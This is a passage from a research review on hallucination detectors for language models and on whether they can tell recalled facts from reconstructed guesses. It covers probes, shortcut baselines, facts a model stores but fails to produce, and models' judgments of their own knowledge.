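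Long answers mix true and false statements, so one score for the whole text is of little use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that score each token as the model writes it. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and labelled names, dates and citations as supported or unsupported. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe scored 0.87, a probe trained together with small adapters inside the model scored 0.90, and semantic entropy scored 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of supported items, the probe with adapters caught about 70 per cent of unsupported ones.

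More recent work has mostly compared such methods under the same conditions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, ran 22 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B and three of them on 11 other models. On HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields, a 2023 probe design and their new one both scored about 0.91 with the Llama model. Every method that learned without correctness labels performed near chance.

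### What a correctness label teaches

The difference between correctness and recall shows up in four answers, three of them familiar from earlier examples and one of them hypothetical:

| Answer | How the model produced it | Label for correctness | Label for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden | From the stored fact | Right | Recalled |
| Jean Marais spoke French | From his first name | Right | Reconstructed |
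| Daniel Ceccaldi spoke Italian | From his surname | Wrong | Reconstructed |
| Astrid Lindgren was born in Denmark | From training text that repeated this | Wrong | Recalled |

Training on correctness rewards a detector for passing the answer about Jean Marais and flagging the one about Denmark, but a detector of recall should flag the first and pass the second.

How a detector treats a correct heuristic answer depends on the signal it uses. If it relies on how familiar the subject is, it will flag a lucky guess about the native language of an obscure Frenchman called Jean. Researchers would count this as a false alarm because the answer is correct, although a recall detector should flag it. If the detector has learned that models are usually right about the native languages of people with typical names, it will let the guess through. Two of the datasets that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used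 ask about people's native languages and citizenship, so their classifier had plenty of opportunity to learn this.

Most detectors will probably fail to flag a falsehood the model has learned well. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data, since the sampled answers agree. They reserve "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples, as when a model sometimes named the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method also misses guesses that stay the same across samples. For example, GPT-2 XL linked the invented name Serok Nuvrome to Ukraine in six differently worded prompts, so its semantic entropy on that question might well be near zero.

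Probes have trouble with consistent errors too. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise patterns in those answers. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Some of those wrong answers may be stored falsehoods and others stable guesses, which repeated sampling can't separate.

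Obeso and colleagues used web search to label items, and treated an item as hallucinated if the search found too little information to judge it. A model that correctly recalled an obscure fact could therefore receive the same label as one that made something up. The labels were also noisy. They matched a human's in 84 per cent of 50 cases, and when the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure missed about a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items.

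They found that a probe on one model scored answers by a different model nearly as well as it scored its own model's answers, with an AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The reading model's activations could reflect whether the text was plausible or agreed with facts that model had stored, but the reading model had no access to the computation that produced the answer, including whether the writing model had retrieved a fact. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be something other than the writing model's recall. This helps anyone who wants to catch errors in a closed model's output, but it weakens the case for treating a high AUROC as evidence about recall.

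Saynova and colleagues' PRISM classifier comes closer to separating recalled from reconstructed answers, because its labels include recall, guesswork and heuristic answers, though these labels are based on indirect signs. Ferrando and colleagues' uncertainty feature, by contrast, is another error detector.

### New datasets, topics and models

A detector of recall should work on factual questions about any topic. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat a measure based on the model's output scores alone. The scoring was also generous, because if a probe ranked answers backwards on a new dataset, the researchers reversed its ranking and counted that as successful transfer. Probes did transfer between some tasks that require similar skills, including between sets of factual questions. The transfer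 between factual sets could come from a signal specific to factual retrieval, but it could equally come from a familiarity signal that all those sets share.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) ran the same kind of test on Gemma 3 12B, training on two question sets and testing on a third. Neither an ordinary linear probe nor the paper's more elaborate method transferred reliably.

Changes of topic within a dataset can be just as damaging. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a probe on the vectors Llama 3 8B produced before answering questions from ParaRel, a set of facts each worded in many ways. The probe's AUROC was 0.89 when the training and test questions covered the same domains, and 0.70 when they covered different ones. The drop was similar for the 70B model, from 0.90 to 0.69.

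The token-by-token probes provide the best evidence of a more general signal. Obeso and colleagues trained them on names, dates and similar items, but the probes also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems, with an AUROC of about 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, while those trained on short answers did worse on long ones, by about 0.10 AUROC. But a signal that detects both false citations and algebra errors is unlikely to be about recalling facts, since a model can get algebra wrong even when it has all the facts it needs.

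Researchers sometimes disagree about how detectable errors are, even in the same dataset. RAGTruth contains answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with labels showing whether the documents support each answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that all 22 detectors they tested on it scored between 0.43 and 0.57, while probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) scored 0.86 to 0.93. The difference may be partly due to the amount of data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers, 400 of them for training, whereas the test set in *Grounding Probes* alone had 2,700. Neither result is strong evidence about recall, because the facts were in the prompt.

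In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts, labels and scoring to make comparisons fairer. How well a detector worked still depended on the task and the model, so no single AUROC describes how good a detector is. Access to internal vectors raised the best achievable scores but didn't reliably improve results.

### How much simpler methods can do

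A probe that appears to detect a model's knowledge may instead be relying on features of the question. Models do better on some topics than others, and they have an even chance of guessing correctly when a question has two possible answers. Seo and colleagues measured this effect with a text encoder of 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts. They trained a classifier on the encoder's vectors for the questions to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier used none of Llama's internal states, yet its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

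On ParaRel, a detector using the question alone reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the probe on Llama's own vectors. On unseen domains, the figures were 0.58 and 0.70. Seo and colleagues subtract one from the other to estimate how much comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge, which gives 6 and 13 percentage points. These estimates are rough, because the two sources can carry the same information and a baseline of 0.83 leaves at most 0.17 to gain. Still, the question alone was enough to achieve most of the probe's lead over chance on ParaRel.

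Dates can provide another shortcut. If a test combines easy questions about old events with questions about events after a model's training data ended, a detector can do well just by detecting mentions of 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore adds obscure questions about earlier events, which the model often gets wrong even though the facts were probably in its training data. It also requires a probe to beat a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as the year, topic, length and keywords. This control takes little work, but according to the paper, most probing studies leave it out.

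A subject's popularity predicts accuracy better than some comparisons with probes suggest. Gottesman and Geva found that raw Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, far below their probe. But page views vary so much that a few very famous subjects can distort such a correlation. When they put page views on a logarithmic scale with thresholds to predict how accurate Vicuna 13B's biographies were, popularity reached 0.65 and the probe 0.66. The probe still outperformed popularity in their other tests. Page views also did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated errors in the work by Cheang and colleagues described earlier.

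*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of answer length often matched or beat semantic entropy. Part of the problem was how answers were marked right or wrong. Many researchers had used ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer could be marked wrong because it was long. When another language model judged the answers instead, the AUROC of one probability-based detector for Mistral 7B on real Google questions fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports this as a 45.9 per cent drop because it divides by the lower figure, but relative to the original score the drop was 31 per cent. Semantic entropy fell less on the same questions, from 0.84 to 0.73.

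A detector's apparent success doesn't always come from differences in answer length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a detector based on the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, the detector's score correlated weakly with length, and the correlation nearly vanished after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models. Length is more likely to distort results when a dataset's creators write the false answers themselves or have a model generate them. In the financial dataset that *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined, hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0.

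The most extreme shortcut arises when the prompt contains the correct answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of their six datasets presented a correct answer and a false one together. On one of them, HaluEval, a score based only on the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. A probe that scores equally well on such data may only be detecting differences in wording.

### What a detector would catch in practice

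A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss the errors that most resemble recall. In an idealised example based on Cheang and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 8B, 520 of 1,000 answers about popular subjects are correct, 140 are associated errors and 340 are unassociated errors. The detector has an AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors and 0.93 for unassociated ones.

Assume that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and set the threshold to flag 10 per cent of correct answers. The share of errors caught is then

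share caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.28)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. The threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average score of a correct answer. The formula gives 28 per cent for associated errors and 79 per cent for unassociated ones.

| Type of answer | All answers | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 520 | 52 | 468 |
| Associated errors | 140 | 39 | 101 |
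| Unassociated errors | 340 | 269 | 71 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **360** | **640** |

The detector cuts the share of wrong answers from 48 per cent to 27 per cent (172 of the 640 answers it passes). Associated errors, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, make up 59 per cent of the remaining errors, up from 29 per cent before filtering.

Real performance would probably be worse, because the two AUROCs come from separate probes, each trained on one type of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained a single probe on both types, its AUROC for unassociated errors was about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for the probe trained on that type alone. With an AUROC of 0.8 and everything else unchanged, the detector would catch only 158 of the 340 unassociated errors, and 283 of the 751 answers it passed would be wrong.

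False alarms also become more of a problem as models improve. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave 3.3 correct answers for every wrong one on TriviaQA, while Llama 3.3 70B gave 12.2. For every 100 errors, a detector that catches 70 per cent of errors and flags 10 per cent of correct answers would catch 70. It would also flag about 33 correct answers from the smaller model and 122 from the larger one. Most of its warnings about the larger model would therefore be mistaken, although its AUROC would be the same for both. Obeso and colleagues found that using their probes to withhold answers reduced errors meaningfully only when about half of the correct answers were withheld too.

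The table also can't show how many of the 468 correct answers the model recalled, because the detector's task was only to find errors.

### What a test of recall detection would need

None of these studies tested whether a detector can separate recalled answers from reconstructed ones when both are correct. To test this, researchers would need to know what was in the training data. They could train a model on invented people, as Zucchet and colleagues did, and write the same number of sentences about each person's job, university and family. They would then randomly add either a birthplace or an unrelated fact to each person's text. The people without birthplaces would be just as familiar to the model as the others, so a detector that relied on familiarity would score about 0.5.

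The model would also need a way to guess correctly. If 80 per cent of people whose surnames end in "-mark" came from the same invented country, the model could often name the right country for someone whose birthplace it had never seen. Researchers could pair each correct guess with a correct answer about someone whose birthplace was in the text, choosing pairs to which the model gave nearly the same probability. A detector could then no longer use correctness or confidence to tell the two groups apart. The coin toss would also remove most clues from the question itself, but researchers should still check for them with a text-only classifier, because the matching could introduce new ones.

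Even when the text gave a birthplace, the model might still answer from the surname. Researchers could check for this using the 20 per cent of people who break the surname pattern. If the model names the right country for nearly all the exceptions in its training text, it has evidently stored most of the birthplaces, although it may combine them with the surname when the two agree. Researchers could also train a second copy of the model with the coin tosses reversed. The same question about each person would then produce a possible case of recall in one copy and a reconstruction in the other.

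The test should also include falsehoods the model has memorized. The training text could give some people a birthplace that contradicts the answer key. When the model repeats that birthplace, a recall detector should classify the answer as recalled, while an error detector should flag it. The last step would be to try the detector on other relations, on facts learned in ordinary pretraining, and on models it wasn't trained on, because a detector that works only on invented birthplaces may have learned something peculiar to them.

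## Facts that models store but cannot produce

A detector that correctly flags a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had stored the right one. Pythia-12B, for example, had probably stored David Guetta's occupation even though it gave the wrong occupation for his alias.

Several groups have looked for facts that a model stores but cannot produce by studying only its behaviour. They find a question that the model keeps getting wrong, change the prompt without giving away the answer, and check whether the right answer now appears. Psychologists used a similar method with people, who recalled words they had just missed when given the names of the words' categories. If the right answer appears, the model may have retrieved a stored fact that the first prompt did not elicit. But it may also have worked out the answer from the new prompt and other things it knows, and the main difficulty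 is telling which happened.

### Original passages and new questions

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* applies this method to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has stored it, the researchers give the model the start of the band's article, stopping just before Paterson's name, and ask it to continue. In another version, they end the same passage with a question about the bassist. They run each version eight times and count the fact as encoded if most of the answers to at least one version are right.

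The standard for knowing a fact is much stricter. The model must correctly answer each of four questions on most tries, and none of the questions includes the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in casual wording. The other two reverse the direction and ask which band Paterson formed with the three others. Models answer these questions both with and without thinking (writing intermediate text before the answer), but they take the passage test only without thinking.

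The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Answers all four questions? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
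| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent of them (26 to 34 per cent in the paper's detailed results). The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model. However, the share of facts that were encoded but not recalled was higher in the larger model, at 32 per cent compared with 13 per cent.

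Obscure facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages, but it directly recalled only 63.3 per cent of those it had encoded. For the most visited fifth, it had encoded 99.5 per cent and directly recalled 84.6 per cent of those. Casual wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

A fact can count as a "recall failure" even if the model can produce it in one direction. If a model names Paterson correctly every time but misses the band in one of the reversed questions, the fact doesn't count as known. In the larger models, 40 to 50 per cent of the facts that failed without thinking failed only in reverse, and the models could produce them when the question ran in the article's direction. Earlier researchers named this the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often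 can't produce A when asked about B.

The reversal problem shrank or disappeared in multiple-choice tests, and nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones. The researchers infer that models store the link in both directions but fail to produce the answer in one. However, when the band "Love and Money" is among the options, a model could start from the band and retrieve its bassist, which requires only the link it learned from the article.

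### Whether completing a passage shows storage

The figure of 95 to 98 per cent depends on the assumption that a model has stored a fact if it can complete the passage. The passages average over 100 words, so a model might guess the fact from the context. To limit guessing, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro select only facts that it judged hard to guess from the passage. They also turned thinking off so that models couldn't work out the answer in writing.

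A model can still combine facts in its layers without writing out intermediate steps, and how easily it can guess a missing name depends on what else it knows. Gemma 3 1B had encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so ordinary patterns of language aren't enough to guess most of them. But GPT-5 has presumably stored far more about Scottish bands, and may be able to infer names that a small model couldn't.

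Even an exact completion doesn't prove a model saw the passage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) therefore calls a passage extractable only if the model can complete it and someone can show it was in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for memorised passages by giving a small model 25 tokens of text it had trained on and checking whether it produced the next 25. Many of the passages it completed were licences and other boilerplate, which a model could probably learn from near-copies.

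Near-copies matter less in the Bobby Paterson example, because a model that learned his name from another page about the band has still stored the fact. The main problem is that the model might guess the name correctly. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by running the passage test on similar facts first published after the model's training data ended. Any that the model completed correctly would have to be reconstructions.

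### Why thinking helps

In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know. The researchers considered three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that at least one of eight answers is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, as in the Oasis and Boardwalk example. Or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself.

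More variety would raise the chance of at least one right answer, but it wouldn't make a model right nearly every time. Thinking did make these models more consistently right, so variety can't be the main explanation. The Gemma 3 models weren't trained to think this way and were only told to reason step by step. In the three larger ones, this instruction raised the chance of at least one right answer but made consistently right answers rarer.

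To tell whether thinking helps by inference or retrieval, the researchers compared facts that a model had encoded with facts it hadn't. Inference should work on both, since it doesn't require the fact itself, but thinking recovered only 5 to 20 per cent of the unencoded facts. The researchers acknowledge that a model without a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. They still favour retrieval as the simpler explanation, because the questions don't require several steps of reasoning.

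This is reasonable but not decisive. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 of the 2,150 facts, and thinking recovered about six of them, so its comparison group is tiny. A model may also take several steps even when a question doesn't require them. If asked which band Paterson formed, it could list candidate bands and check who formed each one. That would use the stored fact, but in the direction the model learned it.

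In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 mostly single-step questions from two sets and replaced its reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with answering without reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less. Part of the benefit of reasoning therefore comes from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of their content.

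The content of the reasoning also matters. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with the same amount of filler. They call this factual priming, after the way one concept brings related ones to mind in people.

One example shows how hard it is to separate priming from inference. Without reasoning, the model said that the tenth king of Nepal was Jitari Malla. When given facts from its own reasoning, including the names of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. It must have stored some fact about Birendra, because the tenth king can't be worked out from the first nine names alone. But that fact may have been that Birendra succeeded Mahendra, the ninth king, in which case the model inferred that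 he was the tenth.

A model that supplies its own supporting facts can also invent them. Gekhman and colleagues sampled the model's reasoning 100 times per question and used web search to check each fact it mentioned:

| Facts in the reasoning | Right final answers, SimpleQA-Verified | Right final answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

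Even among attempts at the same question, those with false facts gave wrong answers more often, so the difficulty of the question alone does not explain the link. This makes it more likely that false facts cause wrong answers, though a poor start to an attempt could also cause both. Choosing only attempts with correct facts would raise expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent, but someone would have to check the facts first.

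Developers can also train models to think better about factual questions. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions, which raised its score on new ones from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. The reasoning didn't look consistently better afterwards, and they remark that the model sometimes seems to "just guess more accurately". The reward would encourage this, since it is the same for a recalled answer and a lucky guess. On the harder SimpleQA questions, the score rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, which wasn't statistically significant. Such a small gain would fit better guessing, but the model may also have stored few of those answers.

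### Recovering a word from its first letter

*Knowing Without Naming* uses a much smaller hint than a hundred words of context, which leaves less room for inference. The researchers gave six open models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word that fits each one. They reworded the definitions so that models couldn't just complete a dictionary entry. A word counted as a failure only if the model gave no acceptable answer in 21 attempts. Models failed on 15 to 29 per cent of the English words and 57 to 72 per cent of the Chinese ones, which were harder by design.

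Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When the prompt added that the word began with "u", the model answered correctly all 20 times. It never answered correctly without the letter or with a wrong one.

That is an unusually clean case, and some of the words would have come out eventually without help. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of producing a word on each attempt, the chance that it misses 20 times in a row is

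0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The fair comparison is therefore with 20 more tries at the same prompt, which the researchers call a matched retry. The table gives the share of failed words that the models then produced:

| After 21 failed attempts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

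The correct cue added 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese, and it helped every model in both languages. A wrong letter did worse than no letter, so the cue didn't work just by prompting the model to try something else. Vague definitions don't explain the gain either, because it was just as large for the 330 English failures where most of the human annotators agreed that the definition fitted only one word.

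To test whether the models were building words from the first letter and the definition instead of finding stored ones, the researchers gave them the first letter of a pseudoword, a made-up word. The models produced the pseudoword in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. When given the first letter of a decoy, a real word that wasn't the right answer, English models produced the decoy 14 to 21 per cent of the time. For the same definitions, they produced the right word 53 to 73 per cent of the time when given its first letter.

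The cue thus leads models to real words they have stored, but the researchers concede that they can't say how. The alternative raised earlier, a search of the vocabulary for a word that fits both the definition and the letter, would also skip pseudowords and decoys that fit the definition badly. A wrong letter would disrupt that search too.

The best evidence for retrieval comes from comparing the target with decoys that fit the definition equally well. English models reached the target for 28.9 percentage points more of the definitions than they reached a decoy. But this result is based on only 44 definitions and has a wide margin of error, and the Chinese models showed no clear preference. The researchers also note that the target could have had other advantages, such as being more common or appearing more often near words in the definition.

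The distinction between recall and reconstruction may not matter much for vocabulary, since the model has the word in either case, but it matters more for facts. If a model were told that a bassist's first name begins with "B", it could reconstruct the name Bobby Paterson by searching for a Scottish musician who fits, without retrieving the fact that he formed the band.

Under the same procedure, the cue recovered 63 per cent of the answers for English words but only 2.0 per cent for 300 facts that weren't about words. The vocabulary result therefore may not carry over to other facts. But the 300 items included arithmetic, and a model may have to calculate those answers instead of retrieving them, so the low recovery rate is weak evidence about stored facts such as birthplaces.

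### Signs that a model is about to fail

The same researchers tested whether four signals could predict a naming failure: how much the model's 20 sampled answers varied, the probability it gave to its own answer being true, the output of a probe on its internal vectors, and the probability of "Yes" when asked whether it could pick the word out of four options. The AUROCs for separating failures from successes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. The probe and the "Yes" probability can be computed without an answer from the model.

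The models' stated confidence, a rating from 0 to 100, did no better than chance. When the question encouraged models to use the whole scale, their ratings still scored only 0.50 to 0.59. The computed signals are more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer.

The computed signals may reflect mainly how hard a word is, rather than a model's knowledge of itself, much as error detectors can pick up on the topic of a question. The average failure rate of the other five models on a word predicted a model's failures better than any of the probes did. In Chinese, a baseline with four measures of the word's difficulty also beat every probe.

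It was even harder to tell what kind of failure had occurred. Models could recognise most of the words they failed to produce, picking the right word from four options in at least three of four orderings. No signal separated these failures from the ones where the model didn't recognise the word either, with one partial exception in English. The models' own reports didn't separate them either. When models could answer "TOT" (tip of the tongue) or "DK" (don't know), the odds of a "TOT" report after a failed attempt were about the same for words they recognised and words they didn't (odds ratio 1.06).

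How often a model reported this state depended mostly on its family. In a wider comparison of 14 models on the English words, Gemma 3 27B reported it four times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. The number of words that models recognised but failed to produce varied much less, from 132 to 521.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Recognizing the right answer is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact, because the model can choose the option that fits best without having stored it. When *Knowing Without Naming* replaced the right word with a decoy, models still chose the decoy in 28 to 41 per cent of cases. A more demanding test is whether a model ranks the right answer above many plausible wrong ones.

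Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this as

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

where each pair consists of a right answer and a wrong one. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. With two right answers and four wrong ones to rank, there were eight pairs. The probability that the model would generate each answer favoured "BMW" and ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised K to 0.625. A probe on its internal vectors ranked all eight correctly.

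Hidden knowledge here means that an internal score, such as the probe's, ranks answers better than any score based on the model's output. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, K, the measure of ranking quality, was on average 40 per cent higher for the probe than for the best output-based score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 7.2 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a right answer in 1,000 tries.

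The probe can't have memorised these answers, since the researchers trained it on other questions. They also chose relations that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. But the probe may still have relied partly on plausibility, as Volvo Buses is an obvious candidate for the maker of a Volvo. It may also have learned to recognise the model's typical wrong guesses, which would favour a right answer that the researchers added by hand because the model never gave it. Repeating the test on a model that was never trained on the facts would show how much these effects matter.

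A simpler approach is to check the model's output probabilities. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that the right answer is often among the most probable candidates even when the model's response is wrong or expresses uncertainty. On its own, this is weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact, because a model with only a person's Scandinavian name to go on will also rank "Sweden" near the top.

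### Recognising a fact before producing it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They compared generation, in which the model names the cure, with verification, in which it accepts the right cure and rejects a wrong one. Because the facts were invented, a model could not identify the right drug by plausibility or from anything else it had learned.

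Every model improved at verifying facts before it improved at generating them. For a while, models could verify facts well above chance but could generate hardly any of them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Training loss did not indicate when the gap between verification and generation opened or closed.

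This is good evidence that models can learn a fact without being able to produce it. The phrase "lost keys" implies that the fact is intact but out of reach. The evidence also suggests that a fact the model can verify but not generate may be only weakly stored, with enough of a trace to favour the right drug over one alternative but not over every other possible answer. Both accounts predict that extra context would help, so recovering the answer with a better prompt doesn't show which is right.

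Verification may also detect only that two things have appeared together. Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to some facts and trained models on the new versions. The models then generated the new answers but verified both the new and the old ones as correct. Both answers had appeared with the same question in the training text, and nothing there identified the old one as wrong. Like the familiarity signals described earlier, verification can show that a model has encountered an answer without showing that the answer is right.

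Similar gaps appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on real data from 2002 to 2024. Both models did best on S&P 500 closing prices, which many sources report, and worst on winning lottery numbers. As the events became more recent, verification generally improved before generation. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they assumed that recent and widely reported events appeared in it more often.

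### What behaviour alone can establish

No number of wrong answers proves that a model lacks a fact, because an untried prompt might still bring it out. When a right answer does follow many wrong ones, it shows that the model retrieved the fact only if one can rule out that the model worked it out from the prompt or from other facts. This is possible with an arbitrary fact, such as an invented cure, but much harder with the name of a band's bassist or a word that fits a definition.

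Even comparing the model with an untrained copy, as suggested earlier, can't always distinguish recall from guessing. If the trained copy answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the untrained copy answers 10, at least 50 of the trained copy's right answers depend on the training text, apart from chance variation between attempts. But when both copies get a question right, the trained copy may have recalled the answer or made the same guess as the untrained one, and we can't tell which from its behaviour.

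## What models report about their own knowledge

A model's answers can't fully reveal how it produced them, so one could ask the model whether it knows the answer. A model that gives "Sweden" as the birthplace of both Astrid Lindgren and the invented Torvald Ekmark might report that it knows only Lindgren's. But that report could be based on cues anyone can see in the question, such as a famous name. Koriat thought people's feeling of knowing has a similar weakness, because it comes from whatever fragments come to mind, right or wrong.

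### Whether models know more about themselves than about each other

If a model draws on its own retrieval to judge what it knows, it should predict its own successes better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which exam questions each would answer correctly. Given only the question, each model predicted the other's results about as well as its own.

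Models often fail on the same questions, which could hide knowledge that a model has only about its own correctness. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. They trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its own vectors or from those of another model reading the same question. On the full sets of questions, using the model's own vectors gave little or no advantage. On the disputed factual questions, it gave a slight one, closing about 5 per cent of the gap between the best probe on another model's vectors and a perfect score. This advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew from there, but it was absent for mathematics.

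The test favours a model's own probe because an outside probe learns partly from signs that the other model will succeed, and on disputed questions those signs lead to wrong predictions. The published figures imply that even so, Gemma 2 9B's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.53 on disputed TriviaQA questions, averaged over layers. So there may be some private knowledge, but not much.

Comparing two answers to the same question is another way to hold difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass text through the same layers several times. Across different questions, a baseline that included features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the models' internal vectors. But the vectors still held some information about which of two answers to the same question was right.

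### A score for the feeling of knowing

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, and computed

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from the probabilities of the two replies. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, J is 0.75. They use "feeling of knowing" only for this behaviour and don't suggest that models feel anything.

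J can be high even when the model fails to produce a right answer. After training Qwen2.5-7B to judge itself, Fu and colleagues selected 1,149 questions on which all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. J averaged 0.41 when those answers varied most and 0.81 when nearly all of them were the same. J may therefore reflect how strongly the model favors an answer, whatever the source of that answer.

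They also put short texts in front of 1,460 questions, leaving out any that contained the answer:

| Text before the question | Average J | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| False sentences on a related subject | 0.77 | 39.7% |

Unrelated words made the model far less likely to judge that it could answer, although it then answered slightly more questions correctly. False but related sentences had the opposite effect. Koriat found something close to this in people. The model's judgment of whether it can answer can therefore change a great deal while its ability to answer hardly changes.

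### Where the judgment arises

Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to locate the judgment. They restored each layer and measured how much of the original yes-or-no reply came back. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovery was strongest about two thirds of the way through the network, whereas Meng and colleagues had found the peak for stored facts at about one third. The later peak was stable across six versions of the prompt, at layer 20 or 21 of 28 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

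The peaks' different depths don't prove that the mechanisms are separate, because the peaks occur at different places in the prompt. The peak at one third is at the subject's name, but tracing an answer also finds a second, later site at the end of the prompt. Tracing the judgment gives a similar pattern, with effects in the early and middle layers at the question and in the late layers at the tokens after it. Even a real difference in depth could mean only that the judgment uses the results of retrieval and so has to come later. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the peaks depend on the prompt, the tokens and the intervention, and that the peaks don't establish a mechanism with a unique location.

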